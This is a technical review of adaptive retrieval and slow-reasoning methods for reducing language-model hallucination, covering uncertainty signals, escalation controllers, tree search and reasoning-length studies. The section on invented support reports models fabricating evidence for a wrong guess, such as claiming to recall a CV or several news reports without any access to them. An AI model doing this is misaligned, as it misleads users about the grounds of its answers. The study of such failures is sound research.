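Adaptive-RAG, a question-only classifier, chooses between no search, one search and repeated searches before the model writes anything. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) tested how well this and other signals identify questions that Llama 3.1 8B cannot answer from memory. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a signal gives more doubt to a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong than to one it gets right, so 0.5 is chance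 level. Adaptive-RAG scored 0.71 on 2WikiMultiHopQA but 0.49 on TriviaQA. A question's wording often shows how many facts it joins, but seldom whether a particular model has learned a piece of trivia.

Token scores come from the fast answer itself. For an answer of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ to a question $x$, the usual formulas are

$$\bar\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid x, w_{<t}), \qquad m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_t^{(1)} - z_t^{(2)}\right),$$

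where $z_t^{(1)}$ and $z_t^{(2)}$ are the two highest logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a mean log-probability of about −0.51. The weakness is that a model may be sure of a fact and unsure how to phrase it. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that phrases with the same meaning can produce different token-level uncertainty, and that the measure mixes missing knowledge with ordinary randomness.

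Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording. The system samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, usually by having a second model check whether each answer implies the other. If $K$ answers fall into $M$ groups and group $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of them, then in the simple version given in *HalluScan* (2026)

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k.$$

Suppose a model answers the question about the 2010 Rosenblatt award ten times. Five replies name Michio Sugeno in various wordings, three name John Hopfield and two name Teuvo Kohonen. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

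$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03,$$

against a maximum of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ for ten different meanings. A program that compared exact strings would report the maximum if no two replies had the same wording. If all ten replies named Hopfield, the entropy would be zero and the answer would still be wrong.

Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as one fast answer, so researchers have looked for more efficient estimates. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes small classifiers that predict the entropy without extra samples, using the network's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. Other hidden-state methods have had mixed results. SeaKR, which uses internal states to decide when to retrieve information,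 reached an AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests but 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where reversing its signal would have worked better.

Stated confidence is often the only option with a commercial model. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) accessed three models through a gateway in July 2026, under the names gpt-5.5, gemini-3.5-flash and claude-sonnet-5, and could not get usable token probabilities from any of them. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Average confidence was 85%, 88% and 66% respectively, while exact-match accuracy was 36%, 38% and 23%. Exact match rejects some correct answers, but too few to explain gaps this large.

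An escalation rule can still work despite such overconfidence. If a model's confidence is 99% when it is usually right and 90% when it is usually wrong, a threshold of 95% separates the two cases well. Dong and colleagues tested this by recalibrating their confidence scores to match observed accuracy. Recalibration didn't change the questions' ranking by confidence or any retrieval decision in the 50 combinations they checked.

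A critique can take the whole argument into account, as in PRIME, but the evidence on models judging their own needs is not encouraging. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model decided when to retrieve help on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and did so on 38.8% of them. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 25 of those problems went from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. Accuracy was highest where the model chose not to retrieve, so its choices tracked difficulty, but they produced no net gain.

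### IDPR: predicting the gain

*When to Think Deeply* (He and Feng, 2026) presents Inhibitory Deliberative Problem Reasoning (IDPR), a system that tries to predict the net gain directly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, first gives a bare answer of about five tokens. A small trained controller network then decides whether to release that answer or call OpenR1-Distill-7B, a model of the same size that writes long reasoning traces.

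The decision rule follows from comparing two utilities. Let $A$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $C$ the number of tokens generated and $F$ a penalty for an answer that the grading software cannot read, with subscripts for fast and slow. Then

$$U_f = \alpha A_f - \lambda C_f - \rho F_f, \qquad U_s = \alpha A_s - \lambda (C_f + C_s) - \rho F_s.$$

The cost of the fast answer appears in both because the system has already paid it, so it cancels:

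$$U_s - U_f = \underbrace{\alpha(A_s - A_f) - \rho(F_s - F_f)}_{\Delta Q} - \lambda C_s.$$

The controller estimates the quality gain $\Delta Q$ and the slow cost $C_s$, which gives the switch score

$$S = \widehat{\Delta Q} - \lambda \widehat{C}_s.$$

IDPR escalates when $S$ reaches a threshold. Apart from the format penalty, this is the net-gain rule with estimates instead of the true probabilities. The controller's inputs are the question, the fast answer and measurements such as log-probability, logit margin, answer length and signs of repetition. He and Feng trained the controller by running both models on the same problems and recording whether each model got each problem right. They set the threshold on 2,000 further problems and tested on another 5,000, half from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and half from harder sources.

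IDPR escalated 410 test problems (8.20%), and accuracy rose from 47.90% to 48.92%. He and Feng report that the slow model corrected 27.07% of the escalated problems, or about 111. Since the net gain was 51 problems, about 60 right answers must have become wrong. The same calculation can be done for the three simpler rules they tested on the same number of escalations.

| How the 410 problems were chosen | Corrected | Overturned | Net | Accuracy (%) |
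|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 55 | 112 | −57 | 46.76 |
| Smallest logit margin | 47 | 50 | −3 | 47.84 |
| Lowest mean log-probability | 87 | 71 | +16 | 48.22 |
| IDPR | 111 | 60 | +51 | 48.92 |

Oddly, the slow model got 57 fewer problems right than the fast model on a random sample (the random row), a deficit of about 14 percentage points. If that sample was typical, always reasoning slowly would have scored around 34%, but He and Feng's main table has no row for that policy. The slow model may have run out of space or produced answers that the software could not read, but the published figures don't show which, if either, was the cause.

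So part of the controller's advantage came from avoiding a weak slow path. A reliable slow model would overturn few answers, and by Jitkrittum and colleagues' argument, plain confidence might then do nearly as well. The results by source are consistent with this. On GSM8K, the log-probability rule reached 61.04% and IDPR 60.96%, a difference of two problems. On the harder half, IDPR gained 1.28 points while the log-probability rule lost 0.20. The controller also received a label for each problem's source, which a deployed system would often lack.

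Average output rose from about 5 tokens per problem to 519, or roughly 50,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. Never escalating scored slightly better than IDPR on He and Feng's own cost-adjusted utility (0.479 against 0.473). A stricter threshold escalated 2.1% of the problems and gained 0.30 points, using 144 tokens per problem.

IDPR is a good demonstration of how to select and count escalations, but all of its test problems are mathematical, so it provides no evidence about factual hallucination.

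### Escalating factual questions to a search

For factual questions, researchers usually study escalation as "adaptive retrieval", in which the model answers from memory unless a signal triggers a search. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 such methods on six tests of 500 questions each. Eight were published pipelines, some of which search repeatedly. The other 27 were general uncertainty measures, which they used to decide whether to run a single search. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. In the table, Natural Questions consists of queries people typed into Google, and SQuAD consists of questions written about Wikipedia passages.

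| Test | Never search (%) | Always search once (%) | Best uncertainty measure (%) | Searches per question, best measure | Best pipeline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 0.81 | 49.6 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 0.96 | 29.8 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 0.28 | 66.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 0.98 | 45.6 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 0.99 | 43.8 |
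| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 0.99 | 14.0 |

TriviaQA is the clearest success. Searching every time lowered accuracy there, while searching on 28% of questions raised it. On the multi-hop tests, the best uncertainty measures searched almost every time, so the results show little about how well they choose when to search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the uncertainty measures reached 38.4% against 45.6% for the pipelines, which is hard to reconcile with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' description of the two as comparable on multi-hop questions. The pipelines' lead more likely comes from searching several times than from recognizing what the model knows, since DRAGIN, the best of them on that test, was no better than chance at this (AUROC 0.46). The methods in the "best" columns were selected after the results were known, and gaps of a point or two on 500 questions could be due to chance.

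Efficiency is still a strong reason to use simple measures. They needed at most two model calls per question, while some versions of the Rowen pipeline needed more than 50. On single-hop questions, the extra calls helped little or not at all.

Dong and colleagues studied when selection is worthwhile. They tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, searching either small pools of passages that usually contained the answer or an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The results below are for TriviaQA with five passages per question.

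| Model and source | From memory (%) | With passages (%) | Corrected (%) | Overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, small pools | 54.1 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 |
| 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 |

With the pools, retrieval did so little harm that always searching was nearly ideal. With Wikipedia, retrieval corrected the 8B model's answers on almost 15% of questions but overturned correct answers on 13%, for a net gain of only 1.4 points. Under a limit of two passages per question on average, escalating by log-probability beat the best fixed or random policy in that setting by 5.1 points. For the 32B model, the best fixed policy was never to search, and selective searching improved on it by only 1.0 point.

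When the limit fell to half a passage per question, selection helped in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. Under that limit, some questions must go without a passage, and the model's confidence is a fair guide to which ones can. It was a poor guide to how many passages a question needs, with an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.58 for choosing between one passage and five.

These gains shrink once the time spent writing the fast answer is counted. For the 8B model on TriviaQA, writing an answer from memory took 107 milliseconds, while searching Wikipedia and answering from one passage took 132. A system that always writes the fast answer first must therefore skip about 81% of searches before it is faster than always retrieving one passage. At equal latency, selection still helped in three of the four Wikipedia settings but in none of the pool settings.

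The difficulty persists in newer commercial models. Sah and colleagues used models' stated confidence to decide when to search on 3,000 questions and reached an average F1 of 0.483, against 0.467 for always searching and 0.401 for never searching. Retrieved passages fell by 20%, but the extra call to obtain the confidence raised total token use to 28% above that of always searching. The best thresholds on their development questions were 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, so two of the models searched unless their stated confidence was 1.0. The OpenAI model searched on at least 96% of questions in every dataset.

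Much of the 0.016 advantage of selective searching over always searching may not come from choosing when to search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the OpenAI model searched on every question under both policies, yet its F1 differed by 0.015 between them. Stated confidence was somewhat predictive of which questions a search would improve (AUROC 0.628). After correction for multiple comparisons, however, selective searching was significantly better than always searching in only two of 18 model-dataset combinations, and significantly worse in one.

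All three studies score accuracy or F1. They don't count wrong answers separately from abstentions, so they can't give a hallucination rate.

### Systems that combine signals

Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, use two signals to choose among several slow paths. Their system, PCC, judges whether a claim is true or false. Its certainty score is the gap between the probabilities of a "true" and a "false" verdict, $|p_T - p_F|$. To score consistency, the model writes one set of explanations assuming the claim is true and another assuming it is false. A second model estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other, and the consistency score is one minus the average contradiction.

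For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model with knowledge of the subject will mention Canberra whether the claim is assumed to be true or false, so its explanations agree. The two scores then determine whether to escalate to slow reasoning.

| | High consistency | Low consistency |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Answer from memory | Search on the point where the explanations conflict |
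| Low certainty | Ask the model what it is missing, then search for that | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence each time |

A system with only a certainty score would release the verdicts in the upper right cell. With GPT-4o on HoVER, a multi-hop fact-checking test, PCC had an F1 of 0.76 for identifying false claims, compared with 0.66 for FIRE, an earlier system triggered by stated confidence. (F1 here combines precision and recall over claims, not shared words.) PCC also scored higher when both systems used the same search module and differed only in the trigger, which is better evidence that the signals themselves help.

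PCC's certainty score can be misleading because it jumps to 1 whenever the two most likely tokens give the same verdict, even if the model is almost evenly split. This would happen if "True" and "true" had probabilities of 0.27 and 0.25, and "False" and "false" had 0.24 each. Wang and colleagues write that broad searching works better than targeted searching when certainty is low and consistency is high, but their table supports this on only one of three tests.

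Other systems check for hallucination while the model is answering. *DioR* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses one detector to estimate from the question whether the model can answer, and another to examine each token as the model writes it. Either can trigger a search. With Llama 2 7B on HotpotQA, exact match was 27.4%, compared with 18.4% without retrieval. Removing the early detector lowered exact match by 0.8 points. Replacing the token detector with a rule that searched whenever a token's probability fell below 0.5 lowered it by 5.1 points, so the trained detector was clearly better than raw probability in this case. Guo and colleagues trained the token detector on continuations of truncated Wikipedia articles. They labelled a continuation as hallucinated if its named entities did not match the original's, so a true continuation about somebody else would also be labelled as hallucinated.

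Synergy of Thoughts, which Shang, Li and colleagues, in *Synergy-of-Thoughts*, describe, uses disagreement between different models. Several small models each propose a reasoning step and score one another's proposals. If the best average score exceeds a threshold, the system keeps that proposal, and otherwise a large model rewrites it. The threshold rises as the small models complete more steps, since errors can accumulate. For $K$ small models with unit cost $C_I$ and a large model with unit cost $C_R$, the system is cheaper than using the large model throughout if the escalation rate $r$ satisfies

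$$r < 1 - \frac{(3K-2)K\,C_I}{C_R}.$$

With three small models at one fiftieth of the large model's price, the system can escalate up to 58% of steps and still save money. At one twentieth, it can't save money at any escalation rate. Shang and colleagues report 94.0% on GSM8K, against 91.8% for a tree search with GPT-4 that cost nearly twice as much. A single chain of reasoning from GPT-4 was cheaper than either and scored 87.8%. Most of their tasks involve puzzles, arithmetic or open-ended writing, so these savings provide little evidence about factual hallucination.

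### Confident errors

Every signal derived from a model's own output can fail when the model assigns nearly all its probability to a false answer. The log-probability is then high, repeated samples agree, and semantic entropy is close to zero. The system returns the fast answer, so a better slow path would not help. Most of PRIME's wrong answers on Amboss were fast answers that had passed its critique.

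Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured how common high-certainty errors are on facts that a model knows. They selected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then reworded the prompts in natural ways and collected the wrong answers. They set a certainty threshold at the value that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors were above this threshold, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty (token probability, the gap between the top two tokens, or semantic entropy).

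Those percentages are shares of errors on known facts, not of all hallucinations, and they come from models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They exclude falsehoods that a model learned as true, which it may state just as confidently. Still, they show that a model can hallucinate without measurable uncertainty.

Larger models help with only part of the problem. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) reports that models are more accurate when their uncertainty is low, and that larger models are more accurate than smaller ones when each is scored on the same fraction of questions, those it is most certain about. But *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) distinguishes errors that vary between samples from errors that a model repeats every time. As models grow, the varying errors become much rarer, while the repeated ones stay about as frequent or increase. A larger model's remaining errors are therefore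 more likely to be ones that checking for agreement among samples can't catch.

Wrong fast answers that pass the check set a minimum hallucination rate. If fast answers are wrong on 20% of questions and 30% of those errors are confident enough to pass, 6% of all questions get a false answer even if the slow path is always right.

A signal from outside the model can lower that floor. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that repeated errors often differ between models, and that adding evidence from a second model's hidden states improved detection considerably. Simhi and colleagues found that different models made errors on largely different questions, even when both knew the relevant facts. Cross-checking between models, as in Synergy of Thoughts, may therefore be more useful against hallucination than asking one model to check itself, though two models trained on similar text can still share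 a misconception.

### Abstention as a third exit

A system that can only release the fast answer or escalate to the slow path must answer every question. With a one-point penalty for mistakes, as in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, an answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth $2p - 1$ points on average. Suppose the fast answer has a 40% chance of being right and the slow answer 45%. The net-gain rule favours escalation if the slow path uses little enough compute. But the slow answer is worth −0.1 points on average, so the system would score better by immediately saying "I don't know", which is worth 0.

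Escalation becomes worthwhile again if the system can abstain afterwards. Suppose the slow path finds clear evidence on 40% of such questions and answers 90% of those correctly, but only 15% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 45%. If it answers only when it finds clear evidence, its expected score is $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ points per question, minus the points deducted for the search.

When a model can abstain, an evaluation also has to count changes to and from abstention. A slow path that replaces "I don't know" with a false answer adds a hallucination but overturns no right answer, so the change isn't included in the tally of corrected and overturned answers. The reduction in hallucinations is the number of wrong fast answers that become right answers or abstentions, minus the number of right fast answers and abstentions that become wrong answers.

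Few of the systems above are built to abstain. Sah and colleagues leave selective abstention to future work. IDPR's utility gives wrong answers no credit but doesn't penalize them, so training doesn't reward declining to answer. An "I don't know" would probably incur the format penalty and score below a wrong number.

Calibration matters more for deciding whether to abstain than for deciding whether to escalate. With a three-point penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is 75%, and applying it requires a probability rather than a ranking. A model that reports 85% confidence on average but matches the reference answer 36% of the time would answer far too often if the system trusted its reported confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also notes that standard uncertainty measures may fail to rise when the retrieved evidence contradicts the answer, so a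 system can retrieve the right document and still give an answer that contradicts it.

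## Slow reasoning from memory alone

Some slow paths give the model more time, more attempts or a judge to compare its drafts, but rely on its parametric memory for every fact. Such a path can reduce false answers by recalling a fact that the fast answer missed, or by leading the model to abstain. It can also turn an "I don't know" into a confident wrong answer. In a small test of one such design, PRIME formed hypotheses and chose among them without documents, and did no better than its own fast answer.

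### HaluSearch: a search over sentences

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Think More, Hallucinate Less* that models often hallucinate about facts they have stored, and that a slower, more careful search through possible answers would recover some of those facts. Their system, HaluSearch, builds an answer sentence by sentence, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, to compare possible sentences before choosing one.

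The root of the tree holds the question. Every other node $s$ holds one sentence, a count $N(s)$ of how often the search has visited it, and a value $V(s)$ for how promising it looks. The program repeats four steps, up to 20 times:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, it moves to the most promising node that it has not yet extended.
2. **Expansion.** The model writes ten candidates for the next sentence.
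3. **Evaluation.** For each candidate, the model completes the answer five times. A reward model, meaning a model that scores outputs, rates the completed answers, and their average score becomes the candidate's value.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program adds this score to the running average of every earlier sentence on the same branch.

The selection step uses the formula

$$\text{UCT}(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}},$$

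where $p$ is the node's parent and $w$ is 0.4. The second term favours sentences that the search has rarely tried. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the search has visited the parent ten times. A sentence with value 0.8 and eight visits scores about 1.01, while one with value 0.6 and a single visit scores about 1.21, so the search tries the second sentence next. At the end, the program follows the highest-valued sentences from the root and returns them as the answer.

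One test question was whether unicorns were easily caught in medieval times. Some of the model's opening sentences treated unicorns as real animals, and others called them mythical. The reward model gave a better score to the branch that called them mythical, and the search continued from there to the answer that unicorns don't exist.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 served as the reward model and rated the risk of hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (very high). The selection formula favors high values, so the software must reverse this scale somewhere, though Cheng and colleagues don't describe the step. GPT-4 also graded the final answers against reference answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B. For HaluEval-QA, the model answered open-ended questions instead of identifying fabricated answers.

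| Method | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 35.6 | 24.5 | 3.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.8 | 33.5 | 4.0 |
| Most consistent of 20 answers | 35.0 | 39.0 | 6.0 |
| Best of 20 answers, chosen by GPT-4 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 5.5 |
| Tree search, GPT-4 as judge | 45.4 | 47.5 | 8.5 |
| Tree search, self-trained judge | 42.6 | 45.5 | 7.5 |
| Tree search, self-trained judge that writes a critique first | 46.2 | 50.0 | 7.85 |

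The gain on TruthfulQA is large, and the tree search also beat every baseline with Qwen2 7B and on three Chinese tests. But choosing the best of 20 complete answers achieves much of the TruthfulQA gain with far less computation. The tree search can generate up to 1,000 complete answers per question, from 20 rounds of ten candidates with five completions each. Cheng and colleagues didn't test how well GPT-4 would do with 1,000 ordinary answers to choose from.

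A bigger problem is that GPT-4 has stored many facts that an 8-billion-parameter model hasn't. If Llama writes the right name once in fifty attempts, GPT-4 may pick it out, and the system's answer then depends on GPT-4's memory as well as Llama's. The self-trained judges address this because they are built from the same small models that wrote the answers, so the finished system doesn't need GPT-4. Cheng and colleagues trained them on scores and critiques that GPT-4 wrote after being given the correct answers, for 1,000 questions from HaluEval-QA and 500 from TruthfulQA, and tested them on other questions.

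With Llama, the self-trained judges did about as well as GPT-4. The results for Qwen2 7B are weaker on SimpleQA, which is the fairest test of these judges because it supplied no training questions. Direct answers scored 5.5%, the search with GPT-4 scored 12.5%, and the search with self-trained judges scored 6.5% without critiques and 8.5% with them. Replacing GPT-4 with self-trained judges therefore removed most of the search's seven-point gain. These tests also look small. Nearly all the SimpleQA scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions, so one point would be two questions.

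Cheng and colleagues report accuracy but not the number of abstentions, so readers can't calculate a hallucination rate from their results. If Llama attempted every SimpleQA question, the share it answered incorrectly fell from 97% to 91.5%.

### What the switch saves

HaluSearch can also answer quickly. A trained switch model selects either a direct answer or a tree search based on the question. At each step of the search, it also determines whether the language model generates one candidate for the next sentence or ten.

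Cheng and colleagues trained the question-level decision on whether the model's direct answers had been wrong. For the sentence-level decision, they labelled nodes from earlier searches as needing slow thinking if their hallucination scores were above a threshold. Both labels reflect how likely the fast mode is to fail, but not whether the search would succeed.

On HaluEval-QA with a self-trained judge, always searching gave 42.6% accuracy and took 53.3 seconds per question. With the highest threshold, which rarely triggered slow thinking, accuracy was 37.6% and the time was 25.4 seconds. Cheng and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight, but direct answers scored 35.6% in the main experiment. If that baseline applies here, the highest threshold reduced the gain from searching from 7 points to 2 while roughly halving the time.

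Adding more candidates or rounds to the search brought smaller and smaller gains in accuracy. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the judge and of the model's own knowledge.

### Longer thinking in 14 models

Most commercial reasoning models appear to the user to write a single long trace, and many let the user choose its approximate length. Zhao and colleagues varied the length in three ways to test whether a longer trace helps on closed-book questions. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA; 600 from FACTS Parametric, which resemble popular search queries; and all 824 from FRAMES, which often require several facts (one asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died).

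| Control | Models | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Grok-3 mini | Low, medium and high (Grok-3 mini: low and high) |
| Thinking budget | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 256 to 2,048 tokens for Gemini, 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude |
| Forced continuation | Three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | Adding the word "Wait" up to 12 times when the model tries to stop |

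Zhao and colleagues instructed most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because those two declined more than 80% of questions with it.

Longer thinking did little for accuracy in most cases. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed on any test. Both versions of Gemini 2.5 were exceptions, gaining over six points on SimpleQA as the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smallest budgets cut their reasoning off partway.

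Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the hallucination rate rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. It fell by about 4 points for Grok-3 mini and 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

To find out where the changes came from, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same questions after shorter and longer reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new hallucinations came from questions it had declined at low effort, and the rest replaced right answers. The improvements also came mostly from changes in whether the model answered. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer after longer thinking, it abstained 93.1% of the time and answered correctly the rest of the time. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the share of abstentions was 88.8%.

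So in these models, longer thinking mostly changed how often they answered. Any system that responds to a fast "I don't know" by thinking longer without a search tool risks adding false answers, because gpt-oss-20b produced nearly all its new false answers on such questions.

The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, where 71.5% of the hallucinations that disappeared when the reasoning budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens became right answers. One question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With the smaller budget, the visible summary of the model's reasoning ended at her hypothetical birth year, 1958, and the model answered Harold Macmillan. With the larger one, the model had enough tokens to combine the facts it had stored, so it worked out the year 1968 and correctly named Harold Wilson.

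Most of these models date from 2025, but newer ones show little benefit from reasoning on another kind of test. *HalluWorld* (2026) measures hallucination in an artificial grid world, whose state determines which statements are true, and doesn't test recall of stored facts. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% at its maximum thinking budget, with most of the increase on questions about causes.

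These findings don't prove that better reasoning makes a model less truthful. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources for such a trade-off and found no comparison under matched conditions that showed an intervention improving reasoning while reducing factual reliability. Zhao and colleagues' experiments don't provide one either, because longer thinking usually failed to improve accuracy.

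### Invented support for an early guess

Zhao and colleagues read the traces of gpt-oss-20b to find out why a model would answer after a long trace when it had declined after a short one. One SimpleQA question is about the year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low effort, the model listed several years between 2009 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain and replied "I don't know". At high effort, it considered 2008, 2004 and 2005, and repeatedly returned to 2005. It then wrote that his CV might list the fellowship under that year and that it recalled seeing his name on the society's website, though it had access to neither. It answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

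Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked about the bond set after a 2006 arrest in Florida. With a budget of 256 tokens, its reasoning broke off and it abstained. With 512 tokens, the summary of its reasoning described several news organisations as agreeing on $2 million, although the model had no search tool. The actual bond was $3,000. The smaller budget prevented a false answer here only because it interrupted the reasoning.

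Zhao and colleagues compare this pattern to confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They also report that wrong final answers first appear proportionally earlier in longer traces, at 45.7% of the way through on SimpleQA at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. Because gpt-oss-20b's traces grew more than eightfold, the wrong answer probably appeared later when counted in tokens. Still, the model seems to write most of a long trace after first mentioning its wrong answer.

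The explanation is plausible, but it is based on reading the reasoning traces of a few models. No experiment removed the invented evidence to see whether the model would then abstain.

Independent attempts may avoid some of this, since one attempt can't build on false claims made in another. Zhao and colleagues also had five models answer each question 15 times and took a majority vote. Accuracy barely changed for most of them, but the hallucination rate fell for all five, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. On SimpleQA, 74% of the hallucinations that GPT-5 mini avoided in this way became abstentions, so voting worked mainly by filtering out answers. It takes about 15 times as much compute as a single attempt, but it is one of the few ways of using more compute on closed-book questions that reliably reduced false answers.

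### Some thinking against none

A fast-then-slow system usually chooses between a trace and almost none, rather than between a long trace and a longer one. Zhao and colleagues also tested this, using each model's lowest thinking setting. The table shows their SimpleQA results, with the last two columns calculated from them.

| Model | Thinking | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Answered (%) | Wrong, as a share of answered (%) |
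|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1 | 24.5 | 44.6 | 55 |
| | Low | 41.4 | 14.9 | 56.3 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | Minimal | 15.0 | 82.4 | 97.4 | 85 |
| | Low | 22.1 | 40.6 | 62.7 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6 | 29.1 | 41.7 | 70 |
| | 256 tokens | 22.4 | 48.1 | 70.5 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 23.0 | 37.5 | 60.5 | 62 |
| | 1,024 tokens | 25.9 | 46.3 | 72.2 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8 | 77.1 | 80.9 | 95 |
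| | On | 3.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 90 |

GPT-5 provides the best evidence that slow reasoning from memory can help. With low effort, it answered more questions and got fewer wrong than with minimal effort, so the reasoning trace, which averaged 477 tokens, must have improved its recall. High effort then raised its hallucination rate by 9 points to about 24%, close to the rate with minimal effort, although its accuracy was still about twice as high as with minimal effort.

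Qwen3-8B had the largest fall in hallucinations of the five models, but its recall didn't improve. With thinking on, it declined two thirds of the questions, and 90% of the answers it still gave were wrong. Its accuracy also dropped slightly, so it must have got a few questions right only when answering fast. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers hardly changed in reliability, but it gave many more of them, so it produced more right answers and more false ones.

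### What the weights contain sets a ceiling

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on every method of this kind, whether it writes one long trace, takes a vote or runs a tree search. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no general pattern predicts. For a question $c$, let $A$ be the right answer, $\hat p$ the trained model, $T$ everything the model outputs while working on the question, and $\hat R$ the final answer. Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

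$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \;\leq\; I(A;T \mid c) \;\leq\; I(A;\hat p \mid c).$$

When a model reasons from memory alone, the trace comes from the model and the final answer comes from the trace. By the data-processing inequality, neither can contain more information about the truth than the weights do. Slow reasoning may help the model find a detail that its fast answer missed, but it can't supply one that the weights don't contain.

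Fano's inequality converts this into a limit on accuracy. Write $K$ for the last of these quantities, the information about the right answer that the weights hold, measured in bits. If there are $m$ equally likely answers,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\leq\; \frac{K + 1}{\log_2 m}.$$

Every question that the model answers but doesn't get right is a hallucination, so

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{answer rate} - \frac{K + 1}{\log_2 m}.$$

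Birthdays are one example, with $m = 365$ and $\log_2 365 \approx 8.51$. Suppose a model has memorised 23.5% of a set of birthdays and has no information about the others. On average it holds $0.235 \times 8.51 = 2$ bits per birthday, so its accuracy can't exceed $(2+1)/8.51$, or about 35%, however long it thinks. At least about 5% of all its responses must be false if it answers 40% of the questions, and at least about 55% must be false if longer thinking leads it to answer 90%.

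The bound is loose. This model could get only about 24% right by giving the birthdays it knows and guessing the rest, so its false answers would be more common than the formula requires. It also doesn't follow from the mathematics that longer thinking will raise the answer rate, which Zhao and colleagues state is an observation.

The limit for the small model alone does not apply to HaluSearch with GPT-4 as its judge, because GPT-4 adds information from its own weights. Even within the limit, slow reasoning can help a great deal if the fast answer used only a fraction of what the model had stored. How much it can help depends on how many of the model's errors concern facts that are in its weights.

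### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

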